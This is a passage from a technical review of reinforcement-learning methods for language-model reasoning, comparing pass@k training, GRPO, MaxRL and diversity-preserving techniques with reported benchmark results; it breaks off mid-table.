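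Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, had already derived almost the same credit in a different way. They applied GRPO to selections of k answers, treating each selection as a single answer that earns a reward of 1 if any of the k is correct. In the example, 55 of the 70 selections succeed, so the mean reward is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.41. Each selection gets the usual GRPO advantage, and each answer gets the average advantage of the selections that include it, which is +0.52 for a correct answer and −0.17 for a wrong one.

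Takashiro and colleagues show that this credit is proportional to their own, apart from the division by the standard deviation. That division changes how much each problem counts. According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, with large groups it makes the method maximise (2/k) · arcsin(√pass@k) on each problem instead of pass@k. Both are highest when the model always succeeds, but training may proceed differently.

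### Training for every k at once

All these methods require the developer to choose k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL) avoids this by training for many values of k together. Its starting point is the fact, mentioned earlier, that the slope of log p is the sum of the slopes of pass@1, pass@2 and so on, each divided by its k. Dividing the pass@k weight by k leaves (1 − p)^(k−1), and adding these terms for every k from 1 to N gives

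(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

As N grows, this approaches 1/p, a problem's weight under maximum likelihood, which here means maximising the logarithm of the chance of a correct answer. Maximum likelihood is the principle behind the cross-entropy loss in supervised fine-tuning.

For each correct answer in the group, the trainer calculates the change to the parameters that would make that answer more likely. MaxRL's estimator adds up these changes and divides by the number of correct answers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning divides by the total number of answers.

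This works because the average over correct answers estimates the gradient of log p however many correct answers there are, except that a group with none contributes nothing. A group of N answers contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Multiplying this probability by 1/p, the slope of log p, gives the weight above.

In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the group's mean reward, so each answer's credit is its reward minus the mean, divided by the mean. GRPO's formula is the same except that it divides by the standard deviation. Because of the subtraction, a group of N answers covers values of k up to N − 1.

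Sampling more answers per problem makes the gradient estimate less noisy in both ordinary training and MaxRL, but in MaxRL it also changes the training objective, bringing it closer to maximum likelihood.

### One group under each method

The table shows the credit that each method gives when two of eight answers are correct.

| Method | Trains for | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
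| GRPO | one answer | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Tang and colleagues | best of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | best of 4 | +0.29 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | best of 4 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| Takashiro and colleagues | best of 4 | +0.43 | −0.14 |
| MaxRL | all k from 1 to 7 | +3.00 | −1.00 |

The absolute sizes of the credits matter less than they seem to, because a developer can partly compensate by adjusting the learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that training slowed as k rose, because the credits shrank, and that a higher learning rate restored the speed.

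In four of the six rows, the credits of the two correct and six wrong answers add up to zero, so each correct answer gains exactly three times as much credit as each wrong one loses. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO, MaxRL and the methods of Chen et al. and Takashiro et al. therefore all push the model in the same direction on any given group, and differ only in how hard they push. None checks whether two correct answers use different approaches, so any gain in variety has to come from shifting effort between problems.

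The next table compares the average weight given to problems of different difficulty, with groups of 16 answers. The first row is reinforcement learning that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by anything.

| Method | Solved 1% of the time | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Pass@8, unbiased | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
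| MaxRL | 14.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Exact maximum likelihood | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

GRPO favours hard problems somewhat, but it also gives more weight to a problem the model solves 90% of the time than to one it solves half the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this may contribute to falling pass@k when the training data contain many easy problems. Training for pass@8 nearly stops improving the model on a problem once the model solves it half the time. MaxRL favours hard problems more strongly than GRPO does, but still improves the model on easier ones.

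The best weight may not be 1/p. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of weights, p^(−γ). Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values favour hard problems even more. Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for each γ that accounts for the finite group size. When γ is above 1, a group with one correct answer moves the model further than a group with many, and this update is noisy because it depends on a single answer.

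Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on how noisy the updates are and on which measure the developer wants to improve, so moving closer to maximum likelihood isn't always better. Zheng supports this with mathematics and simplified examples, not with results from trained language models.

### Gains at small and large k

The table compares ordinary training with training for the best of several answers. In each row, both runs started from the same model and used the same training data.

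| Study | Model and test | Pass@1, ordinary → new | Larger k, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, k = 8 | Llama 3.1 70B, CodeContests | 26.2% → 20.6% | pass@100: 39.8% → 51.8% |
| Walder and Karkhanis, k = 8 | Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2% → 20.7% | pass@16: 42.6% → 48.4% |
| Walder and Karkhanis, k = 8 | Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 37.7% → 35.8% | pass@16: 61.0% → 71.9% |
| Walder and Karkhanis, k = 8 | Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 (easy) | 2.0% → 26.7% | pass@16: 8.2% → 44.5% |
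| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, Enigmata puzzles | 12.9% → 17.9% | pass@k: 21.3% → 29.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, Enigmata puzzles | 45.2% → 44.5% | pass@k: 56.0% → 57.4% |

Performance with several tries improved in every row, though by very different amounts. Tang and colleagues trained for k = 8, yet the gain was larger at 100 tries than at 10. The gain also carried over to TACO, another set of programming problems. On its hard problems, pass@100 rose from 11.8% to 18.0%, and pass@1 was nearly unchanged at 7.8% against 8.1%.

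The method made less difference on problems the model could already solve. When Tang and colleagues trained the same size of model on MATH with k = 4, about 90% of its groups of four answers already included a correct one, and ordinary training did just as well. On HARP, a harder set of math problems, training for pass@4 gave a clearly higher pass@4 than ordinary training, although they measured this on the training problems. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, the advantage during training didn't carry over reliably to the test problems.

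Walder and Karkhanis also ran Tang and colleagues' method, using all 16 answers in each group as one set. On MATH with the Gemma model, this gave a pass@16 of 44.8%, compared with 48.4% when they trained for k = 8. Training for the 16 tries used in the test was worse than training for 8, probably because the larger k made the gradient noisier.

Some of their smaller differences are less reliable. On HumanEval, their ordinarily trained Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.07 points from its second try and 1.77 points from its third and fourth together. Each extra try adds less to a model's pass@k than the one before, so if the 0.07 were exact, the third and fourth tries could add at most 0.14 points. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so sampling noise could explain the mismatch, and differences of a point or two in these results mean little.

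The gain on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, is too large to be noise. With ordinary training, the Gemma model solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once. Training with k = 8 raised this to 84%. Pass@1 also rose sharply, because a model can only learn to repeat a solution it has already found. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

The ordinary run in this comparison only subtracted the mean reward, as in the first row of the weights table, so it gave hard problems less weight than GRPO does. GRPO alone might therefore have produced some of the benefit.

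Chen and colleagues compared their method with a version of GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model gained much more than the larger one, and the results on cryptography puzzles help explain why. The smaller model reached 1.2% on these puzzles with ordinary training and 14.0% with training for pass@k. The larger model reached 95.8% with ordinary training, so it had little left to gain.

Training for pass@k on puzzles also helped the smaller model slightly on AIME 2025, which was not part of its training. Pass@1 was 7.1%, compared with 5.4% after ordinary training, and pass@k was 22.4%, compared with 19.1%. The test has only thirty problems, so these differences are weak evidence.

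### Changing k during training

A developer can change k during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained one model for k = 8 during the first 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model did as well as an ordinarily trained model with one try and better with two or more.

Chen and colleagues also followed training for pass@k with ordinary training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this second stage raised the overall puzzle score from 17.9% to 30.8% at pass@1 and from 29.8% to 40.6% at pass@k. Most of the gain on cryptography puzzles came during this stage, when the score rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, two-stage training ended only 1.6 points above ordinary training alone at pass@1 and 1.9 points above it at pass@k.

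The second stage added more training, and the main results include no equally long run of ordinary training for a fair comparison. The smaller model might eventually have learned the cryptography puzzles without the first stage, but this is less likely because Chen and colleagues found that models tended to stop improving under ordinary training.

They also tried choosing the kind of credit separately for each problem. Problems on which the model's answers were already varied got ordinary credit, and the rest got pass@k credit. This did better than using either kind for every problem.

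### MaxRL against GRPO

The main MaxRL experiment is a closer comparison. It trained the pretrained models Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem and 1,000 training steps for both MaxRL and GRPO. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. Its pass@k at large k was higher than both GRPO's and the pretrained model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

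The same paper reports that MaxRL makes repeated sampling up to 20 times more efficient. In the best case, a model trained with MaxRL needed about one-nineteenth as many samples as the GRPO model to reach the same pass@k. The smallest improvement was a factor of 2.3. The claim assumes a perfect verifier that can pick out the correct answer.

A large factor like this can come from a modest difference in the number of problems solved. Pass@k rises slowly when k is large, so catching up by a few points can take many more samples. For example, if each doubling of the samples adds two points, a lead of just under nine points is worth about 20 times as many samples. The saving is still useful to someone who wants to reach a particular score and has a reliable checker.

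Smaller experiments tested how MaxRL behaves with more computation or less data. On computer-generated mazes, where a very small model never saw the same training maze twice, GRPO with 128 answers per maze did worse than MaxRL with 16. On grade-school arithmetic, a 360-million-parameter model went through the same training problems up to 50 times. GRPO improved faster at first, but MaxRL overtook it at pass@1 after about 30 times through the problems. MaxRL was also the only method that stayed above the starting model's pass@k for much of the training.

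Another experiment used image classification, where the exact maximum likelihood gradient is easy to calculate. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training, as the theory predicts. Reinforcement learning with the usual reward barely improved the model, because it rarely guessed the right label at the start.

Even when models, data and the number of training steps are matched, changing the weights also changes the size of the updates, as Zheng points out. At the same learning rate, a method may therefore look better only because its updates are a better size. This matters because, in the F-GRPO experiments described earlier, lowering GRPO's learning rate recovered most of the pass@256 that the proposed remedy recovered. To separate the effect of the weights from the effect of update size, researchers would need to tune the learning rate for each method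 or compare updates of equal size.

MaxRL is also limited to answers that are simply right or wrong. Walder and Karkhanis's method and MaxPO can also use partial credit.

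## Does training for many answers make the single answer worse?

Developers who train for pass@k sometimes find that pass@1 falls, even though training for either one pushes the model in the same direction on any single prompt. Barakat and colleagues explain this by looking at many prompts together.

### How improving one prompt can hurt another

Training on one prompt can hurt another because the model uses the same parameters for both, an effect that Barakat and colleagues call prompt interference. Let p(x) be the chance of a correct answer to prompt x, and let g(x) be its gradient with respect to the parameters. If the dot product g(x) · g(x′) is negative, a small step along g(x) raises p(x) but lowers p(x′).

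The earlier question with two possible answers is an extreme case, because any step towards B helped when B was right and hurt when A was right.

The gradient of pass@1 over all prompts, written G here, is the average of g(x). The agreement score of a prompt is

a(x) = g(x) · G

If a(x) is negative, improving the model on x lowers average pass@1. Some prompts can have negative scores, but the plain average of all the scores is |G|², which is never negative. Training for pass@k uses a weighted average instead, with w(x) = k(1 − p(x))^(k−1), and this average can be negative:

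(pass@k gradient) · G = E[w(x) · a(x)] = E[w] · |G|² + Cov(w, a)

A small pass@k step therefore lowers pass@1 when

Cov(w, a) < −E[w] · |G|²

The covariance is negative when prompts with large weights tend to have low agreement scores. Since hard prompts get the large weights, pass@1 falls when improving on them harms performance on other prompts enough to outweigh the benefit of improving on the easier ones.

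### An example with two prompts

Barakat and colleagues give an example of a model with two parameters that chooses between two answers. The model barely distinguishes an easy prompt from a hard one, but the two prompts have opposite correct answers. It gets the easy one right 86% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time.

The agreement scores, in thousandths, are about 2.1 for the easy prompt and −1.3 for the hard one. With equal weights they average 0.4, so a pass@1 step raises pass@1. For k = 10, the hard prompt's weight is 3.9 and the easy prompt's is close to 0. In the formula, E[w] · |G|² is 0.7 and the covariance is −3.3. Their sum is −2.6, so the pass@1 and pass@10 gradients conflict.

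One large pass@10 step raises success on the hard prompt from 10% to 21% and lowers it on the easy prompt from 86% to 72%. Average pass@1 falls from 48% to 46%, but average pass@10 rises from 83% to 95% because ten tries still almost always solve the easy prompt.

A larger k makes conflict more likely if the harmful prompts are also the hard ones. Suppose the model solves every harmful prompt at most 10% of the time and every other prompt at least half the time. Raising k by one then multiplies the weight of the harmful prompts, relative to the others, by at least 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If a tenth of the prompts are harmful, and no other prompt helps more than three times as much as each harmful one hurts, conflict is certain when k is at least 7. If the harmful prompts are easy, a larger k reduces their influence.

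### Conflict in real models

Barakat and colleagues looked for conflict in language models by measuring gradients for two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1, using problems from the MATH dataset. The main test, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, used 86 problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time and 464 that it solved more than 85% of the time. The average agreement score was positive with equal weights and negative with pass@k weights. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same result, though its test included 627 easy problems and only 29 hard ones.

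This test was deliberately severe. It left out problems of medium difficulty, which normally contribute much of the pass@1 gradient, and used only the parameters of the model's final hidden layer.

Barakat and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 and tested it on all 500 problems in MATH-500. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

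| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

The model's pass@1 fell by 2.4 points, while its pass@8 rose by 1.7 points. Pass@8 rose throughout, so general damage from training probably did not cause the drop in pass@1. However, the experiment covers one small model and one value of k, and it has no matching run of ordinary training.

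The evidence from programming is weaker. About 6% of pairs of HumanEval problems interfered negatively for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, as did 23% of pairs from another benchmark, MBPP, for Llama 3.1 8B. But in nine of the ten pairs with the strongest interference (five from each benchmark), the model solved both problems more than two-thirds of the time, so pass@k training would give them little weight. In two of these pairs, the model had solved both problems in every sample. The true gradient should be close to zero when there is almost nothing left to improve, so some of the measured interference is probably noise.

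### Worse than what?

Earlier studies also reported lower pass@1 after training for pass@k, but their baseline was ordinary training, not the starting model. Walder and Karkhanis trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems for four values of k and tested it on HumanEval.

| Trained for | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 67.4% | 72.8% |
| k = 2 | 64.9% | 75.9% |
| k = 4 | 64.3% | 77.8% |
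| k = 8 | 63.6% | 79.3% |

Training for just two tries accounts for most of the drop in pass@1. On MATH, training the same model for k = 8 instead of k = 1 lowered pass@1 from 51.2% to 48.6% and raised pass@16 from 56.8% to 61.9%.

These gaps can arise without conflicting gradients, because training for pass@8 puts very little weight on problems that the model already solves half the time. Pass@1 can rise under both kinds of training but rise less under pass@8 training.

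The loss also varies within a single study. Tang and colleagues found a drop of 5.6 points on CodeContests but only 0.3 points on the easy part of TACO. When they used PPO as the underlying algorithm, training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 on CodeContests from 24.9% to 21.2% but raised it on TACO, from 27.5% to 28.0% on the easy part and from 7.3% to 7.6% on the hard part. Pass@100 rose by 8 to 10 points in all three cases.

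### The case against pass@k as a training goal

Yu (2025) argues in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a model but unsuitable as a training objective. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k shows that the model can reach correct answers but rarely gives them. Yu argues that training for pass@k only rescales the pass@1 gradient on each example, and does so badly when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds on that example.

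The weight is near its largest value when p is close to 0, but most groups then contain no correct answer to apply it to. As p approaches 1, the weight approaches zero.

Yu also shows that extra tries add less as a policy concentrates on one correct way of answering. If a single try fails with probability δ, then

pass@k − pass@1 = δ − δ^k

With k = 8, the gap is about 30 percentage points when δ = 0.3 and 1 point when δ = 0.01. Yu concludes that generating k samples during training becomes redundant and developers should use methods that encourage exploration directly.

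Neither pass@1 nor pass@k training can reward a correct answer that the model never samples. The point about rare successes therefore shows that training for pass@k doesn't solve the problem of exploration, but not that it makes the problem worse. When a success does appear, the larger weight that pass@k training gives it helps the model learn from it, which may be why pass@1 also rose on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that Walder and Karkhanis used.

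The shrinking gap is a weaker objection. When the model almost always solves a problem, the gap closes because there is little left to gain, and the smaller weight on that problem leaves more of the training for others. Barakat and colleagues also answer the claim that pass@k offers no distinct training signal. The pass@1 and pass@k gradients are parallel on each prompt, but their averages over prompts can point in different directions and even conflict.

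### When both measures rise

Chen and colleagues, who trained models on the Enigmata puzzles, argue that exploring more widely and answering reliably can reinforce each other. Their 7-billion-parameter model also improved on KORBench, a reasoning benchmark outside its training tasks. Ordinary training raised its pass@1 only from 36.5% to 37.7%, while training for pass@k raised it to 47.7%. Pass@k was 45.6% after ordinary training and 63.5% after training for pass@k.

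Pass@k training did not improve single answers in every model. For Seed1.5-VL-Small, a ByteDance model that accepts images, average pass@1 on two benchmarks was 63.7% after ordinary training and 63.0% after pass@k training. Following pass@k training with ordinary training raised pass@1 to 64.4%. This schedule also produced the highest pass@k, 80.7%, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training alone.

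Together with the earlier results from Walder and Karkhanis, this supports training for a large k first and a small k later. The large k helps the model find solutions to hard problems, and the small k makes it use them more reliably. But the second stage can still make the model worse at some kinds of problems. On the sequence puzzles, one of the seven groups in Enigmata, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 14.1% to 10.6% and its pass@k from 18.3% to 12.9%, even though both overall scores rose sharply.

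Chen and colleagues also blended the two kinds of credit within each problem. The more often the model solved a problem, the more its credit came from the pass@k formula, which makes only small changes on easy problems. The blend beat plain pass@k training on both pass@1 and pass@k. Shifting even more weight to the hardest problems improved pass@k quickly at first but slowed the gains in pass@1.

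Methods that don't train for pass@k can also improve both measures. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, a single run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the proposed method reached 46.6% at pass@1 and 73.9% at pass@32 on five benchmarks, compared with 42.6% and 69.4% for GRPO. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) tests a method that anchors the policy to its base model, and reports gains over GRPO in both pass@1 and coverage at large k across three training runs. A developer using GRPO may therefore be able to improve one measure without lowering the other.

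A theoretical argument in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) suggests that such gains can't always come without a loss. The paper treats a model as a fixed set of strategies, chosen with the same probabilities on every prompt. If each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the prompts, any change that raises pass@1 must lower success on at least one prompt.

The result depends on that specialisation. Liu gives an example with three prompts and three strategies, each the best on one prompt. Replacing a 60/40 mix of two specialists with a strategy that is good at everything keeps success at 96% on the first prompt and raises it from 94% to 96% on the second and from 50% to 100% on the third. Unlike Liu's model, real models can also choose a strategy to suit the prompt and improve their strategies. The theorem explains how a trade-off can become unavoidable, but it doesn't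 show that current models have reached that point.

### One reliable answer, with useful retries

Someone who needs a dependable first answer should set a minimum for pass@1 and compare it with the pass@1 of both the starting model and a model given equally long ordinary training. The best-supported choice so far is to train with a modest k and finish with a stage at k = 1. Barakat and colleagues suggest checking whether the hard prompts have negative agreement scores before training for a large k. They also propose capping the weights, or adjusting any update that would lower pass@1, but they haven't tested either in full training runs.

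Some of the loss may also disappear at a low temperature. Pass@1 is an average over random samples, so it falls when a model spreads its probability across several answers, even if the right one remains the most likely. In the two-prompt example, always giving the more likely answer scores 50% both before and after the pass@10 step, because that answer is still right for the easy prompt and wrong for the hard one. A low temperature can't help if training has made a wrong answer the most likely.

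The first answer and the retries can come from different policies. For the question with two possible answers, a system that answers A first and B on the retry is right 60% of the time on the first try and always right within two. The best single policy for two independent tries is right 52% of the time on the first try and 76% within two. Separate policies require storing a second set of weights, although this could be a small set added to a shared model.

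## What else keeps a model's answers usefully different?

Training directly for pass@k, as Walder and Karkhanis do, rewards a model for solving more problems within k tries, whether or not its correct answers take different approaches. Researchers have also tried to preserve variety by changing other parts of training, such as the KL penalty or the way a model learns from its mistakes. A model can vary its wording, or its mistakes, without solving anything new, so more varied answers help with checkable problems only if pass@k also rises. Most of these researchers compared their method only with ordinary training, so it's often unclear whether these methods would beat training for pass@k.

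### A penalty for losing old answers

The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's own answers, so it stays small when the policy drops a rare route. *The Choice of Divergence* tests a penalty that averages over the original model's answers instead:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = E[log π_ref(y | x) − log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π_ref

This version, called forward KL, grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of those answers approaches zero. Only the second term depends on the policy, so reducing the penalty amounts to fine-tuning the model on answers it gave before reinforcement learning.

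The researchers first sample eight answers to each training problem. If the original model solves a problem at least six times (seven for Qwen models), they store a correct answer and use that problem only for the penalty. They train on the other problems with ordinary reinforcement learning and no penalty, so the policy can change freely where it still has much to learn. They also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a milder measure that stays finite even if the policy gives an answer zero probability.

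Storing the answers may matter as much as the choice of penalty formula. The usual GRPO code estimates the penalty from the policy's current samples, which no longer include routes the policy has dropped. This could explain why Song and colleagues' models lost variety even though their penalty pushed toward preserving it.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, using a dataset called Bird. The model didn't train on Spider, another set of database questions. The mathematics column averages six tests with 8 to 64 tries per problem.

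| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, the usual penalty preserved pass@16 about as well as forward KL did, and every trained model in the table scored below the original model. The new penalties helped most on tasks outside the training data, where they prevented nearly all of the forgetting in mathematics but less than half of it on Spider.

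These runs also changed which problems received reinforcement learning, but that doesn't seem to explain the gain. When the Jensen–Shannon penalty had almost no weight, pass@16 was 68.1% on Bird and 80.8% on Spider, close to GRPO's results. Pass@16 rose to the figures in the table only when the researchers increased the weight.

A version with stronger protection applied both reinforcement learning and the penalty to every problem. Its Pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6%, slightly above the original model's, but its accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

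Results also varied between models when the researchers trained on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k was 65.4% before training, 67.7% after GRPO and 70.7% with the Jensen–Shannon penalty. For the Llama model, the figures were 55.1%, 51.8% and 54.2%, so the penalty reduced the drop but did not raise pass@k above its starting level.

### Learning mainly from wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one model only by rewarding its correct answers and another only by penalising its wrong ones, to separate the two effects.

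Training a model on a correct answer makes each token in that answer more likely and every alternative less likely, including alternatives that would also have led to a correct answer. Training on a wrong answer makes its tokens less likely and the alternatives more likely, with the most plausible ones gaining most. Training on wrong answers also stops once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem.

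Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight answers per problem. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% / 96.9% | 6.1% / 46.7% | 41.0% / 100% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% / 91.2% | 11.6% / 43.3% | 62.6% / 92.5% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% / 96.9% | 10.0% / 53.3% | 60.9% / 100% |
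| GRPO | 76.3% / 95.5% | 10.3% / 50.0% | 61.7% / 97.5% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6% / 96.7% | 10.6% / 56.7% | 62.0% / 97.5% |

The model trained only on wrong answers gained nearly as much at pass@1 as the GRPO model, and its pass@256 never fell below the original model's. Training only on correct answers caused the clearest loss, lowering pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points. The other two tests are small, and on AIME 2025 the 6.7-point gap between GRPO and Weighted-REINFORCE amounts to two problems.

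Weighted-REINFORCE (W-RF) trains on both correct and incorrect answers but gives correct ones only a tenth of the weight. Bayesian Boundary Gating builds on W-RF, and its experiments showed that W-RF's protection of answer diversity wore off in long training. One likely reason is that correct answers, even with less weight, keep updating the policy after it has mastered a problem.

In a second experiment, training on wrong answers had no clear advantage over GRPO. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. On MATH, the model trained on wrong answers reached 94.0% at pass@1 and 98.0% at pass@64, and the GRPO model reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Training only on correct answers didn't help.

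Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for models that already have strong abilities, such as the Qwen models. Penalising a mistake can only shift probability to answers the model was already reasonably likely to give, so a weaker model may gain little.

Some mistakes may also be more informative than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. It proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then using those answers as training material.

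### Sharing credit among likely tokens

Penalising a wrong answer can also concentrate a model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. One large update against the 60% token might change these to about 44%, 44% and 12%. An update of the same strength against the 30% token would give 81%, 11% and 8%, because the freed probability goes to the token already in the lead.

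*SimKO* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tracked this concentration during training. After GRPO, the top candidate for the next token had an average probability close to 1. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the typical probability of the second and third candidates had dropped to between one in a hundred million and one in ten billion. Across training methods, greater concentration was associated with lower pass@k.

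Much of this concentration is harmless, since more than 80% of tokens mainly serve grammar and formatting. SimKO therefore changes the updates only at tokens with high entropy, where the reasoning could plausibly branch:

- **In a correct answer**, the token that the model chose keeps most of the credit, and its few most likely candidates share the rest.
- **In a wrong answer**, the penalty is larger if the chosen token was the model's top candidate.

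The first change may give some of the shared credit to tokens that would have led to a wrong answer, because the verifier has checked only the answer the model wrote. Limiting the credit to the top candidates reduces this risk. Spreading it over the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, would also encourage nonsense.

Peng and colleagues found that SimKO had a higher pass@k than GRPO for k up to 256, without lowering pass@1. A later version of the paper, *Beyond the Sampled Token*, reports gains of 17.6 points at pass@1 and 4.1 points at pass@256 over the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It also compares against direct training for pass@k, which is unusual for methods of this kind.

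### Rewarding variety itself

A more direct approach is to give the model extra reward for varied answers. The simplest version rewards entropy, but entropy doesn't distinguish useful options from useless ones. A model that splits its probability evenly between two sensible next tokens has the same entropy as one that gives a single token 93.5% and spreads the other 6.5% over a thousand useless ones, though only the first has a real second option. This may partly explain why Gai and colleagues found that rewarding entropy helped on a number puzzle with many solutions but hurt on MATH.

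Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that an entropy bonus on all answers made the wrong ones more varied. They calculated that the bonus raises the probability of any sampled token that the model gives less than about a 37% chance. This could do harm in a wrong answer, where that token may be the mistake. They therefore apply the bonus only to correct answers, and they average it over tokens so that longer answers don't automatically get a larger bonus.

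They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on grade-school problems with and without this bonus. The bonus raised average pass@1 on four mathematics tests from 62.2% to 64.4%. It also made the answers more varied in both wording and equations. Different equations are better evidence of different methods than different wording. But the main results cover only pass@1, so they don't show whether the extra variety helped the model solve more problems when given many tries.

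Yao and colleagues also compared 12 existing models. Among those with a pass@1 above 40%, models that used more varied equations were more likely to solve a problem within 16 tries after failing it once. The correlation was strong in this group but absent among the weaker models. Variety may therefore help only when a model can already reason well enough to produce good alternatives.

Other methods compare whole answers. Mahajan and colleagues list several that reward an answer for being rare or for differing in meaning from others in its group. They tested UpSkill, which explicitly rewards variety. It trains a model to have several distinguishable "skills" and draws one answer from each. The task was to build a valid arithmetic expression from three digits. A single policy trained for several tries, with no reward for variety, had a higher pass@5 than UpSkill. This comparison is direct but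 covers only one simple task and a very small model.

### Averaging an early and a late model

Some variety is lost before reinforcement learning starts. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to math problems for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell.

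To see what the model was losing, they sampled 100 solutions to each question in a grade-school test. As fine-tuning went on, the solutions contained fewer distinct final answers and became closer in meaning. They also used fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, which rewording alone wouldn't change, so the model was converging on a single line of reasoning for each question.

One remedy is to average two saved versions of the model, one from after the first pass and one from the end of training. Each parameter in the new model is halfway between its values in the two versions. The result is one ordinary model, so it needs no extra compute to run. Averaging recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. When a reward model or majority vote chose among the answers on MATH500, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the fully fine-tuned one.

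Two simpler remedies, stopping fine-tuning early and sampling at a higher temperature, raised pass@k but lowered pass@1. Dang and colleagues explain the difference by how evenly a model's successes are spread across problems. Fine-tuning lowered the average error rate but made success less even, leaving more problems that the model almost never solved. Averaging the parameters of the two versions lowered the error rate and also made success more even. This describes the improvement but doesn't fully explain why averaging produces it.

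The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Starting from it, GRPO reached a higher pass@1 with less data than when it started from an early or a late version. Dang and colleagues also prove that, in a simple case with several equally good answers, reinforcement learning doesn't restore variety that fine-tuning has removed, with or without a KL penalty.

Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 or 2 billion parameters, and the problem was milder in a larger one. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 examples that included DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, pass@k didn't fall, but it rose more slowly. Averaging still improved both pass@1 and pass@k on AIME 2024.

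### Training without gradients

Evolution strategies are an older family of methods that improve a model's parameters by trial and error. At each step, the trainer makes many copies of the model, adds small random changes to every parameter in each copy, and scores the copies on some problems. The trainer then moves the original model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored above average. This needs less memory than GRPO because it doesn't require calculating gradients.

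Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared this method with GRPO using the same amount of computation. They trained three models on grade-school mathematics and tested each on six tasks. They trained a fourth, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on harder mathematics and tested it on four sets of competition problems. Each cell shows average pass@1, then average pass@32.

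| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0% / 80.2% | 42.9% / 79.9% | 41.5% / 80.9% |
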